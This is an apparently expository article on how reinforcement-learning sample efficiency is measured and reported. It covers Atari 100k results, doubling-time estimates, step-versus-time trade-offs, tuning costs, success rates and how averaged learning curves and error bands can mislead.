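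Researchers still use scores from training episodes. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tracks the average score over the most recent 100 episodes throughout training. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) has no separate test phase and scores its agent, Wayfarer, on the last 10% of a 200-million-frame run. The paper also reports results by area under the learning curve. By that metric, Wayfarer's relative position on the mean improved, and on every aggregate measure it matched or passed DreamerV3, a widely used method that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Wayfarer must have compared better earlier in training than at the end.

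### Two hours of Atari

Even 10 million frames is about 46 hours of play, and people can learn Atari games in minutes. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) tested how well a program could do with a limit of 100,000 environment steps, which is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes at normal speed. Their own runs were slightly longer, at 102,400 steps and 114 minutes. Other researchers adopted the limit and the 26 games, and the test became known as Atari 100k. The games don't require advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum and colleagues point out, so a good result doesn't show that an agent can cope with games that do.

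SimPLe, the method Kaiser and colleagues tested, gets more out of each real step by learning to predict the game. It first plays at random and uses the recorded play to train a neural network that predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action. The controller then practises in this predicted game, collects more experience in the real one, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Prediction errors build up, so a stretch of practice typically lasts only 50 steps and starts from a real recorded position. Over a whole run the controller takes 15.2 million steps in the predicted game, roughly 150 for each real one, but only the real steps count towards the limit.

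In more than half of the games, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, needed at least twice as many steps to match SimPLe's score at 100,000 steps. In Freeway, it needed more than ten times as many.

Two years later, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which searches ahead in a learned model before it acts. It was the first agent to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median with two hours of experience. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), by Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, presented BBF, which exceeds the human level without planning ahead, partly by using much larger networks. The paper already discussed a harder target for research on sample efficiency. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the scores again.

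The table gives human-normalised scores. The BBF figures are taken from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), and the Simulus and ITC figures from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), which introduced ITC. The others come from *DyMoDreamer* (2025), *NASDAQ* (2026) and the two EfficientZero papers.

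| Method | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| Simulus | 2025 | 1.65 | – |
| ITC | 2026 | 1.62 | – |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | 0.93 | – |
| DQN, with 500 times the experience | 2015 | 2.20 | 0.96 |

The highest mean and median here are more than two years old, but research hasn't necessarily stopped, because not every new paper is an attempt at the record. For example, the NASDAQ method's mean of 0.93 is below the 1.25 its paper lists for DreamerV3. *DyMoDreamer* compares its agent with other methods that learn a model of the game, but leaves out EfficientZero V2, which also learns one.

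In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues improved on BBF, but only on a version that uses less computation. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks and averages their estimates of how good each action is. To save computing time, they gave both agents a replay ratio of 2, although BBF does best at 8. MeanQ-BBF had an *interquartile mean* (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the results) of 0.96 against BBF's 0.84, and used about eight times the computation. This isn't a record, because BBF's published interquartile mean is 1.045.

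Small differences between rows of the table mean little, since DreamerV3 has a mean of 1.25 in one of these papers and 1.12 in another. The papers also run the benchmark under different rules. In Freeway, an agent that acts at random almost never gets across the road, so it has no reward to learn from. *DyMoDreamer* uses a special exploration setting for this game alone. Its agent averages 6.4 points in Freeway, while DreamerV3 scores 0, a method called DIAMOND scores 33 and the human reference is 30. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) runs the benchmark without the randomly repeated actions that Machado and colleagues recommended to guard against memorisation.

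The mean and the median can also rank algorithms differently. After 38 days of play per game, DQN has a higher mean than EfficientZero but a lower median, because huge normalised scores in a few games can raise the mean. For example, a Breakout score of 400 normalises to 13.8, which alone adds 0.53 to the mean of 26 games.

### How fast has the field improved?

Atari 100k compares the scores that methods reach with a fixed amount of experience. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, instead compared how much experience methods needed to reach a fixed score, to estimate how fast the whole field was improving. A method that needs $S$ steps to reach that score has a sample efficiency of $1/S$. Dorner preferred this to comparing scores because a method that needs half the steps always uses half the experience, but a doubled score may not mean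 doubled skill.

Dorner read the step counts off published learning curves, noted the best result so far at the date of each paper, and fitted an exponential trend to those records. The trend gives a doubling time, the number of months in which the experience needed for a given score falls by half:

| Task | Score to reach | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | DQN's median | 11 months |
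| 57 Atari games | Median of C51, a later and stronger method | 18 months |
| HalfCheetah, using the simulator's own measurements | 2,000 | 9 months |
| Walker Walk, using camera images | 400 | 5 months |

Depending on the task and threshold, sample efficiency doubled about every 10 to 18 months for Atari, every 5 to 24 months for robot control from simulator measurements, and every 4 to 9 months for robot control from images. The choice of threshold matters a great deal over several years. Doubling every 11 months makes learning about 44 times as efficient in five years, while doubling every 18 months makes it only about 10 times as efficient.

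Over the same period, the largest amount of play used per Atari game rose from 200 million frames (38 days) in 2015 to 90 billion (more than 47 years). The record median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on experience, and about every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames. Dorner inferred that roughly half of the progress in record scores came from using more experience, although both trends were based on few data points.

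The learning curves were noisy, so a curve that crossed a score early by luck could set a record that stood for years. The curves also rarely reached the maximum scores reported in the same papers. This gap was second largest for DQN, the starting point, which may have made later progress look faster than it was. The trend also can't continue for long, since extrapolating the Walker Walk line would have an agent learning the task from a single step within six and a half years.

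Nobody appears to have published an update of these estimates, but the Atari 100k results allow a rough check. DQN needed up to 200 million frames to reach a median of 0.96 on the 26 games, and EfficientZero passed that level with 400,000 frames less than seven years later. That is a 500-fold gain in sample efficiency, or about one doubling every nine months. This is slightly faster than Dorner's range for Atari, but it rests on two systems and a set of games without the hardest exploration problems. It also compares an agent designed for a small frame budget with one that wasn't.

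The newer results in the first table aren't enough to extend this estimate, because they give the score each agent reached in 100,000 steps but not when it passed DQN's level. Researchers would need the learning curves to find that point.

### What a budget leaves out

The agent's score when the budget runs out may be far below what it could eventually reach. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a mean score of 3.74 for DreamerV3 after 2.5 million steps, about three times its score on Atari 100k, though on a different set of games. DQN's mean after the same 2.5 million steps is only 0.25, but its mean on the 26 games of Atari 100k was 2.20 after 50 million steps.

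The choice of cut-off can also make the same lead look larger or smaller. Suppose one agent climbs steadily from 0 to 100 over the first half of a run and then stays there, while another does the same in half as many steps. Measured by area under the learning curve, the quicker agent is 50% ahead over the first half of the run but only 17% ahead over the whole run. Their final scores are equal.

Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient TDMPC* that their robot-control method matches the final score of BMPC, the method it builds on, in 57% fewer steps. Their headline chart shows a lead of over 45% in area under the curve, but it covers only the first half of each task's budget. They explain in the appendix that they chose this range to highlight the method's early lead. This is reasonable if the reader cares about early progress, and the paper also includes the full curves, but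 the 45% shouldn't be taken as the lead over a whole run.

An algorithm also scores better when its settings are tuned for the budget. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for 1 million steps, not 100,000. When other researchers retuned it for very small budgets, its sample efficiency improved more than tenfold by Dorner's account, mainly because it made more learning updates per step. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe overall, with each scoring higher in 13 of the 26 games. Two of the leftmost points on Dorner's chart of Atari progress were essentially this 2017 method with new settings. A tenfold improvement is more than three doublings, so part of the apparent progress may reflect a change in what researchers were tuning for.

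Finally, the step count usually starts when the agent begins the task, and leaves out anything it learned before. In one chart in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a dashed line marks the score of a method that learns from recorded data, and the caption says that the method uses no environment samples. It needs no new samples, but somebody had to collect the recordings. Human demonstrations raise the same problem. Leaving such data out of the count can be sensible if collecting it costs almost nothing, which Dorner notes may be the case when people have to do the job anyway.

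Counting an agent's actions leaves out what it learned beforehand, and this omission is much larger for language models. *Tycho* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, and compared them with recorded human play, first by levels completed and then by number of actions. On the levels it completed, an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 used fewer actions than the official human baseline, which was 1.43 times the agent's count. That count doesn't include the enormous amount of text the model had already learned from. People also have prior knowledge, and Kaiser and colleagues suggest that they learn Atari games so quickly partly because they already know that planes fly and balls roll.

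## Counting computation, elapsed time and tuning

A step count also leaves out the computation between steps. MeanQ-BBF, for instance, used about eight times as much computation as BBF to outperform it. Using more computation to save steps can be a bad trade in a fast simulator, where a million more steps can take less than a minute. Long computation also slows research, since an engineer who waits a day for each result can test only one idea a day.

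*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for people who train a controller in simulation and then use it elsewhere. They can often run many more simulated steps, but the time each training run takes limits how often they can revise a design. Papers that introduce new methods tend to emphasize steps over running time. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), for example, plots scores against steps in the main text and reports the running time of its robot-control method only in an appendix.

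Counting only the hours or steps in a successful run leaves out the tuning and failed runs it takes to get one working controller.

### Buying samples with computation

The most direct way to learn more from each environment step is to raise the replay ratio. A larger network can also help, but each update then takes more computation. Other methods, such as SimPLe, train the agent inside a learned model. Some use the model to plan, comparing the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. If the finished controller still plans, it repeats that computation every time it acts.

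The same trade-off appears in theory. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that first estimate a model and then plan with it can often achieve the best possible sample complexity, but they need more memory and computation.

Extra updates don't help every method equally. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised the replay ratio of two robot-control methods, MR.Q and Newt. MR.Q kept improving, while Newt improved slowly and gained less from each increase. Too many updates can also do harm. Many methods train a network to predict future reward, using targets based partly on its own predictions. *FlashSAC* points out that repeated updates can therefore compound the network's errors.

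To convert steps into hours, let $N$ be the number of steps, $e$ the time the environment takes for one step, $u$ the time for one learning update and $\rho$ the replay ratio. If choosing an action takes almost no time, then

$$T = N\,(e + \rho u)$$

Suppose a low-ratio method needs 1 million steps with one update per step, while a high-ratio method needs half as many steps but makes eight updates per step. Each update takes 5 milliseconds, and each simulator step takes 1 millisecond. The low-ratio method finishes in 1,000,000 × 6 milliseconds, or 1 hour 40 minutes. The high-ratio method takes 500,000 × 41 milliseconds, or about 5 hours 42 minutes, which is more than three times as long despite using half the experience.

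Now add a parallel method that uses each batch of experience briefly and throws it away. It needs 100 million steps, but 2,048 copies of the simulator running together supply 100,000 steps a second. Collecting the data takes about 17 minutes, and the updates take another 10. The last column shows the same three methods on a single robot that needs 100 milliseconds per action:

| Method | Steps | Updates per step | Time in simulation | Time on one robot |
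|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratio | 1 million | 1 | 1.7 hours | 29 hours |
| High ratio | 500,000 | 8 | 5.7 hours | 19 hours |
| Parallel | 100 million | very few | 27 minutes | 116 days |

The high-ratio method overtakes the low-ratio one when a step takes longer than

$$e^* = u\,\frac{N_2\rho_2 - N_1\rho_1}{N_1 - N_2}$$

where 1 marks the low-ratio method and 2 the high-ratio one. Here that is 30 milliseconds. If the computer can make its updates while the robot is moving, the high-ratio method does better still, because its 40 milliseconds of updates fit inside each 100-millisecond step. The robot times then become about 28 and 14 hours.

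### When the ranking changes with the axis

The parallel method in the table resembles PPO, which learns only from experience its current controller has just collected. PPO therefore needs many steps, but thousands of simulators can supply them at once. In July 2026 Hamed and colleagues compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model and plans with it. Both are known for sample efficiency. They trained each method from six random seeds on 18 simulated control tasks, using computers with Nvidia A100 graphics processors. PPO ran in 2,048 simulators at a time, and the other two ran in one, as they usually do.

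SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong scores in the fewest steps, but in the same training runs PPO often reached them in the fewest hours. This reversal was particularly clear on finger-spin, a task in which a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning.

The comparison uses common set-ups in which only PPO had parallel simulators, so it can't show which algorithm is faster under equal conditions. The step charts show the average of six runs, while the time charts highlight each method's best run and draw the other five faintly behind it. A method with one quick run and five slow ones would therefore look better on the time chart than on the step chart. The experimenters calculated the hours by multiplying step counts by the average time per step, which they measured over a representative stretch of training.

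FlashSAC, a version of SAC rebuilt to run in 1,024 simulators at once, shows how much the parallel simulators matter. It makes only two updates for every 1,024 new steps according to the paper's text, or for every 2,048 according to its table of settings. To compensate, it uses networks with 2.5 million weights instead of the usual 0.2 to 0.5 million, and each update learns from 2,048 stored steps. In tests on four robot tasks, *FlashSAC* found that larger networks and fewer updates both made learning faster in elapsed time. Most work on sample efficiency has instead raised the replay ratio, the number of updates per new step.

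Its developers compared FlashSAC with PPO on 25 tasks in fast simulators. They gave PPO 200 million steps and FlashSAC 50 million, which meant that PPO used about three times the computation. On the 15 tasks with grippers or four-legged robots, FlashSAC was only slightly ahead. On the ten with humanoids or many-jointed hands, it reached higher scores in much less time. They also trained controllers for a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1:

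| Skill on the real robot | FlashSAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing 15-centimetre stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

So reusing stored experience doesn't have to be slow. PPO's advantage in the July study may owe a good deal to SAC's use of a single simulator, although FlashSAC differs from ordinary SAC in many other ways. When FlashSAC's developers had only one simulator, they chose one update per step, about 500 times as many as in the parallel version. New experience arrived so slowly that it made sense to use more computation on each piece.

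The paper's timing protocol makes its reported hours easier to interpret than most. The developers measured simulator time separately for every environment, on a machine with an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D processor and an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. They measured update time only once for each kind of input, using a humanoid task for inputs read from the simulator and a walking task for camera images, and reused those figures for all other environments. The totals are therefore estimates, but another laboratory could substitute its own simulator time to estimate how long training would take. The four hours reported for the stair-climbing controller come from a different machine, with an A100 and 4,096 simulators.

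An algorithm that leads when scores are plotted against training steps can also lead when they are plotted against hours. Newt learns one model of many tasks and plans with it. MR.Q trains its network to make similar predictions about what will happen next but doesn't plan with them. In June 2026 Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained both for 10 million steps, with five seeds, on ten groups of control tasks and games. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups when scores were plotted against steps. It also reached high scores sooner in the five groups for which they plotted scores against hours.

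Obando-Ceron and colleagues also trained one agent of each kind on 200 tasks at once. After 2 million steps, MR.Q had an average normalised score of 0.11 and Newt had 0.08. MR.Q's lead then shrank to between 5% and 8%, and the two finished close together. In this comparison, Newt's planning took extra time without saving any experience. Earlier tests of Newt had lasted 100 million steps, but the researchers chose a shorter limit because differences in sample efficiency show up best in shorter runs. Planning might still help later in training, but MR.Q stayed ahead in the runs they extended to 50 million steps.

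### In defence of counting steps

Elapsed time depends on the program as well as the machine. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, noticed that experiments written in Julia or C++ ran about a hundred times faster than similar ones in Python. A gap that large could outweigh most differences between learning methods. A laboratory with older computers can't directly check a claim that a method needs forty minutes, though it can still check one that the method needs 500,000 steps.

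Relative times are easier to compare. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the length of each training run as a multiple of the baseline method's, so 0.99 means 1% less time. It also reports how many steps agents needed to reach 99% of the best result of any method in the comparison. Readers can multiply relative step count by relative time per step. For example, a method that needs 30% fewer steps, each taking 1.2 times as long, reaches the threshold in 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of the baseline's time. This ratio can still change with the hardware, because a better graphics card speeds up a large network but not a simulator that runs on the main processor.

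Counting arithmetic operations avoids that problem, so researchers who train language models often plot scores against computation. But two methods that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time if one spends longer waiting for its environment.

On physical equipment, steps are often the scarce resource. Robots can't run faster than real time, and few laboratories own 2,048 of them to run in parallel. Mostakim, Batley and Saha (2026), in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications*, give the example of cooling a data centre, where each episode covers a year of weather. They could simulate as many years as they liked, but an agent that needed twenty episodes would take twenty years in a real building.

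For a system that slow, counting steps and counting hours give much the same ranking. Because $e$ is so much larger than $\rho u$, the elapsed time $T$ is close to $Ne$, and a method that halves the steps also halves the time. The rankings can differ when the environment is fast, as in Tetris, where one method saved samples but not time. Simulators that compute complicated contacts between objects or render camera images fall between these extremes. A paper that gives $N$, $e$, $u$ and $\rho$ separately lets readers calculate $T$ for their own case.

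### Who pays for the settings

Jordan and colleagues call the usual way of handling settings *tune-and-report*. A researcher tries many settings, keeps the best, runs the method on them with several random seeds and publishes the average. The published results leave out the tuning runs, so a method that works only after long tuning can score higher than one that works immediately.

They give an extreme example in which every weight in the controller's network is treated as a setting. Tuning then does all the learning, and the "method" plays perfectly from its first reported step. Ordinary tuning is a milder form of this, since a well-chosen learning rate or amount of exploration already contains information about the task.

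Jordan and colleagues proposed scoring a method together with its rule for choosing settings. If a method had no such rule, they drew its settings at random from fixed ranges for every run. They ran 11 versions of standard algorithms 10,000 times each on 15 small tasks, for 1.65 million runs in all. Each algorithm's overall score was roughly the chance that one of its runs would do at least as well as a rival's, with extra weight on the tasks and rivals that lowered its score.

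Two algorithms that adjust their own learning rates scored highest, at 0.46 and 0.44. The next best scored 0.16, and PPO scored lowest, at 0.05. The top two were clearly ahead of the other nine, but there wasn't enough data to rank those nine. All 11 performed close to the optimum when their settings happened to be good, so tuning each algorithm and reporting only the tuned result would have hidden most of the difference.

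PPO's last place needs careful interpretation because the score depends on the ranges from which settings are drawn. Adding bad settings to a range lowers the score even if the algorithm stays the same. In practice, most people start PPO from settings that have worked before instead of drawing them at random. Jordan and colleagues answer that if random settings are all anyone can offer, nobody yet knows how to set the algorithm automatically, and a user with a new problem will have the same difficulty. Their score therefore reflects both the algorithm and the available knowledge of how to use it.

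Tuning doesn't have to be repeated for each task if the same settings work on many. FlashSAC used the same settings for all 25 tasks in the fast simulators, except for the weight given to later rewards, while competing methods had settings tuned for each task. Somebody still had to find those settings, but a user with a new robot may be able to skip the search.

### The expected best of several settings

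Most users do more than pick a setting at random but less than tune thoroughly. In 2019 Dodge and colleagues suggested that papers on language processing report the best score a reader can expect after trying $n$ settings, for a range of values of $n$.

Suppose a researcher has tried $B$ settings at random and sorted their scores so that $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_B$. The estimate is

$$\hat{V}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

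The first power is the chance that $n$ random picks from the list all come from its lowest $i$ entries. Subtracting the second power gives the chance that the best pick is entry $i$.

In an invented example with five settings per method, method P scored 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and method Q scored 5, 10, 20, 50 and 95.

| Settings tried | P, expected best | Q, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
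| 2 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 77.8 |

P is the better choice for someone who can make only one attempt. With three or more attempts, Q is better on average. A tune-and-report table would show only two numbers, 60 for P and 95 for Q.

The last row looks low because trying all five of Q's settings would certainly find the 95. The formula allows the same setting to be picked twice, which makes its estimates too low when $n$ is close to $B$. Replacing the bracket with $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{B}{n}$ rules out repeats and removes this bias. It also puts Q ahead after two settings, by 58 to 55, so with lists this short, the choice of estimator can change the winner. Both versions assume that the user can tell which setting did best.

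Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied this idea in 2022 to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded experience without acting. Offline methods take no environment steps while learning, so a step count can't distinguish them. But the user generally has to try the trained controllers in the real environment to find out which settings worked. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov plotted the expected best score against the number of controllers a user can try, and found that the preferred algorithm depended on that number.

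A much larger offline study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026), trained 162,864 controllers with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of robot control, navigation and Atari play. It generally tried 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset and used nearly a million GPU hours, or about six per controller.

For robot control and navigation, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. For Atari, the ranking was largely settled after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising. A short search can therefore find a good controller without giving a fair comparison between algorithms. Tuning also reversed an existing result. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ was ahead of the algorithm IQL with settings based on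 the original papers, but IQL was ahead after tuning.

The study judged whether the ranking had settled by comparing it with its own ranking after the full search, so agreement had to be perfect by the end. A longer search might have changed the ranking again. Part of the search also favored settings similar to those that had already done well, so its progress curves may not match the formula for random picks.

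Omi and colleagues then compared how much scores varied between settings and between random seeds. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal. Running more seeds, as is usually advised, makes a baseline's average score more precise but does not correct for bad tuning.

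The study also shows how much uncounted environment experience tuning can use for a method that officially needs none. Each test lasted 100 episodes, so a search over 50 settings uses 5,000 episodes.

### The price of one working controller

Even with fixed settings, some runs fail. If a share $p$ of runs succeed, a user needs $1/p$ runs on average to get one success. Mostakim and colleagues therefore divide the time a successful run takes to reach the target score, $T_\tau$, by the success rate:

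$$C = \frac{T_\tau}{p}$$

They used this to judge SPAN, a network they built from smooth curves that each cover a small part of its input. The rival was a standard network with an equally small number of adjustable weights. Each ran from 20 seeds on seven control tasks. On four of these tasks the winner changed twice. The targets were an expert's score on LunarLander and HalfCheetah, half of it on Hopper and a quarter of it on Walker2d, and the first number in each pair belongs to SPAN:

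| Task | Steps to target | Hours to target | Successful runs | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 618,000 / 810,000 | 1.01 / 0.94 | 90% / 60% | 1.1 / 1.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 698,000 / 900,000 | 12.9 / 10.5 | 60% / 10% | 21.5 / 104.6 |
| Hopper | 475,000 / 715,000 | 5.1 / 3.5 | 90% / 10% | 5.6 / 35.5 |
| Walker2d | 535,000 / 590,000 | 10.5 / 6.5 | 65% / 20% | 16.2 / 32.4 |

SPAN needed fewer steps on all four tasks, but it was slower in elapsed time because each step took longer. On HalfCheetah it ran 15 steps a second, compared with 24 for the standard network. Counting failed runs puts SPAN ahead again, by a factor of nearly five on HalfCheetah.

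The formula undercharges for failure, however. It bills a failed run for only as long as a successful one takes to reach the target, but a run that never gets there normally continues to the end. If a whole run takes $T_{\text{full}}$, the expected cost is

$$C' = T_\tau + \frac{1-p}{p}\,T_{\text{full}}$$

Suppose a failed HalfCheetah run lasts 1 million steps, which takes 18.5 hours with SPAN and 11.6 with the standard network. The total times then become about 25 and 115 hours, so SPAN still takes less time, though by a slightly smaller margin. Stopping hopeless runs early would shorten the total for either network.

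The estimates of hours needed per success are also uncertain. The standard network succeeded in two of 20 runs on HalfCheetah (10%), which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. By the simple formula, each success could take anywhere from 33 hours to more than 800. SPAN's 12 successes against the standard network's two are too many to attribute to chance, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The limit on network size may also have hurt the standard network, which normally has many more weights.

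The time per success also depends on what counts as success. Mostakim and colleagues counted a run as successful once the agent reached the target in five consecutive tests of 30 episodes each, even if its performance later fell. On a pole-balancing task, all 20 runs of the standard network passed, but many later lost the skill, and the learning curves suggest that only about half would count as successes if judged at the end of training. The published figure of 54 minutes per success is therefore right for a user who saves the controller when it passes, but the time is at least twice as long for one who keeps the final controller.

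## Whether one number can summarise learning

The lead passed from SPAN to its rival and back as the measure changed. Some researchers think it is a mistake to respond to such reversals by looking for a better metric, because ranking methods by any single score shows little about how each one learns.

### Picking winners or explaining them

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 144 reinforcement-learning papers with experiments from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 131 (91%) compared scores on standard tasks. Only 51 (35%) ran a controlled experiment on how a method works, which Jordan, White and colleagues call a *scientific test*. Their main objection to benchmarks is that a table of scores shows which method won but not why. Patterson and colleagues make the same point with a comparison from J. N. Hooker (1995). If structural engineers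 experimented only by holding contests between whole bridges, they would learn which bridge won but little about steel.

In one example of a scientific test, Jordan and colleagues compared ways of exploring a small maze, running each one 100 times. A reward of 5 lay ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 lay 17 steps away. Some agents received a bonus for actions they had rarely tried, while others began their episodes in places they had seldom visited. Besides recording the usual score from the start, the researchers compared the reward each agent could expect from every position with the most it could have expected there. Unlike the score from the start, this comparison showed that agents that began in seldom-visited places learned to behave well over more of the maze, though none came close to the best possible behaviour everywhere.

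Their other objection is that a trustworthy ranking takes many runs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, more than 37 million runs, and treated the results as the true values. Then they drew small samples from them, as if each sample were a published experiment. With every task weighted equally, the 95% intervals missed the true values too often unless there were about 100 runs per algorithm on each task. Even then, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more unless one was far ahead, whereas many influential papers have used between one and five runs.

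Scientific tests can need many runs too, as the maze experiment did. The authors respond that researchers can choose a question that suits the number of runs they can do. Someone who can do only one run could pause it, switch the exploration method for a short time, measure what changes, and return to the saved state.

Castro argues that Atari scores matter only if the methods also work elsewhere, since hardly anybody needs a superhuman Atari player. An overall score is a poor guide to whether they do, because it depends on choices that readers may not notice. In games with several lives, for instance, the experimenter can end an episode when the agent loses one. Two popular software packages do this by default and two don't, and the choice can change DQN's scores considerably. Castro also compared DQN with its successor Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, and which one did better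 depended on the subset.

Castro writes that an evaluation that looks only at the aggregate "is failing to see the trees for the forest". The paper recommends analysing each game separately and asking where a method gains, what those games have in common and whether the gains persist when the settings change. Testing many games separately can produce false positives. If two identical methods play 57 games, a test with a 5% error rate will show a "difference" in about three of them, so a pattern found this way needs a fresh experiment to confirm it.

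### What an average curve hides

A learning curve shows more than a single number, but the published curve is usually an average over runs at each time step. Suppose ten runs last 10 million steps each. Every run scores 0 until the agent learns how to play, and 100 from then on. The agent learns at 2 million steps in five of the runs and at 8 million in the other five.

| Steps (millions) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
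|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each early run | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each late run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average curve | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

No run ever scored 50 or matched the average curve, which suggests that the method half learns the task, stalls for 6 million steps and then recovers. Reading steps to threshold off this curve is also misleading. The curve passes 40 at 2 million steps, when half the runs have learned nothing, and 90 only at 8 million, long after the other half have mastered the game. Averaging the runs' own crossing times gives 5 million steps for both thresholds.

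The median doesn't help much, because one more early run would make it 100 at 5 million steps and one more late run would make it 0. If the ten discoveries were spread evenly over training, the average would rise in small, regular steps, and the method would appear to learn gradually even though each run learned suddenly.

Readers usually judge how much runs differ from the shaded band around the average. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, compared the learning curves in a selection of key papers and found no agreement on what the band means. Many papers shade one standard deviation either side of the average. The TD3 paper shades half of one, the SAC paper shades everything from the lowest run to the highest, and another paper shades a 95% confidence interval. Several don't explain their band or don't have one. At 5 million steps in the example, with equal numbers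 of early and late runs, the possible bands are:

| What the band shows | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Average ± one standard deviation | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Average ± half a standard deviation | 25 to 75 | 25 to 75 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the average | 20 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
| Average ± one standard error | 34 to 66 | 45 to 55 |

The bands in the last two rows describe uncertainty about the average, so they shrink as the researcher adds runs. With 100 runs, the standard-error band makes the method look very consistent, although every run is at least 45 points outside it. Patterson and colleagues suggest using a *tolerance interval* to show how much runs differ. It estimates the range that contains a stated share of all possible runs, such as 90%, and its width doesn't shrink to zero as runs are added.

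Huang and colleagues found that papers are just as inconsistent about the rest of the chart. Some older papers plot learning against policy updates instead of environment steps, and some don't specify whether the scores come from training or from separate tests. Several papers smooth their curves, but only one of those examined explains precisely how. Smoothing would turn the sudden jumps in the example into gentle slopes.

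### Real runs with two outcomes

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (June 2026) showed that scores from repeated training runs often don't follow a bell curve, the shape that an average and a standard deviation summarise well. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, 11,800 runs in all, and recorded each run's average score during training. A standard test found a significant departure from a bell curve in about 68% of cases, and many of those distributions were lopsided or had two peaks.

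On one task, in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around 0. A band of one standard deviation around the average didn't reach them. A little algebra explains why. Suppose that a share $p$ of runs score 0 and the rest score $H$. Then

$$\text{average} = (1-p)H, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = H\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When some runs score 0 and the rest all reach the same positive score, a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean excludes the failed runs if they are a minority. The top of the band is then also higher than any run's score. For example, if 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the band runs from 193 to 927.

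Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure of spread based on percentiles, which doesn't assume any particular shape:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

Here $P_{95}$ and $P_5$ are the scores that 95% and 5% of the runs fall below. For tasks without known limits, they use the highest and lowest scores observed. For the chart, they rank whole runs by average score, draw all of them faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so each highlighted line shows a single actual run.

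They then compared four methods on 48 of the tasks, including TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. The table gives scores during training as percentages of the maximum, averaged over tasks:

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 95th-percentile run | 35.1 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Median run | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
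| 5th-percentile run | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Spread | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

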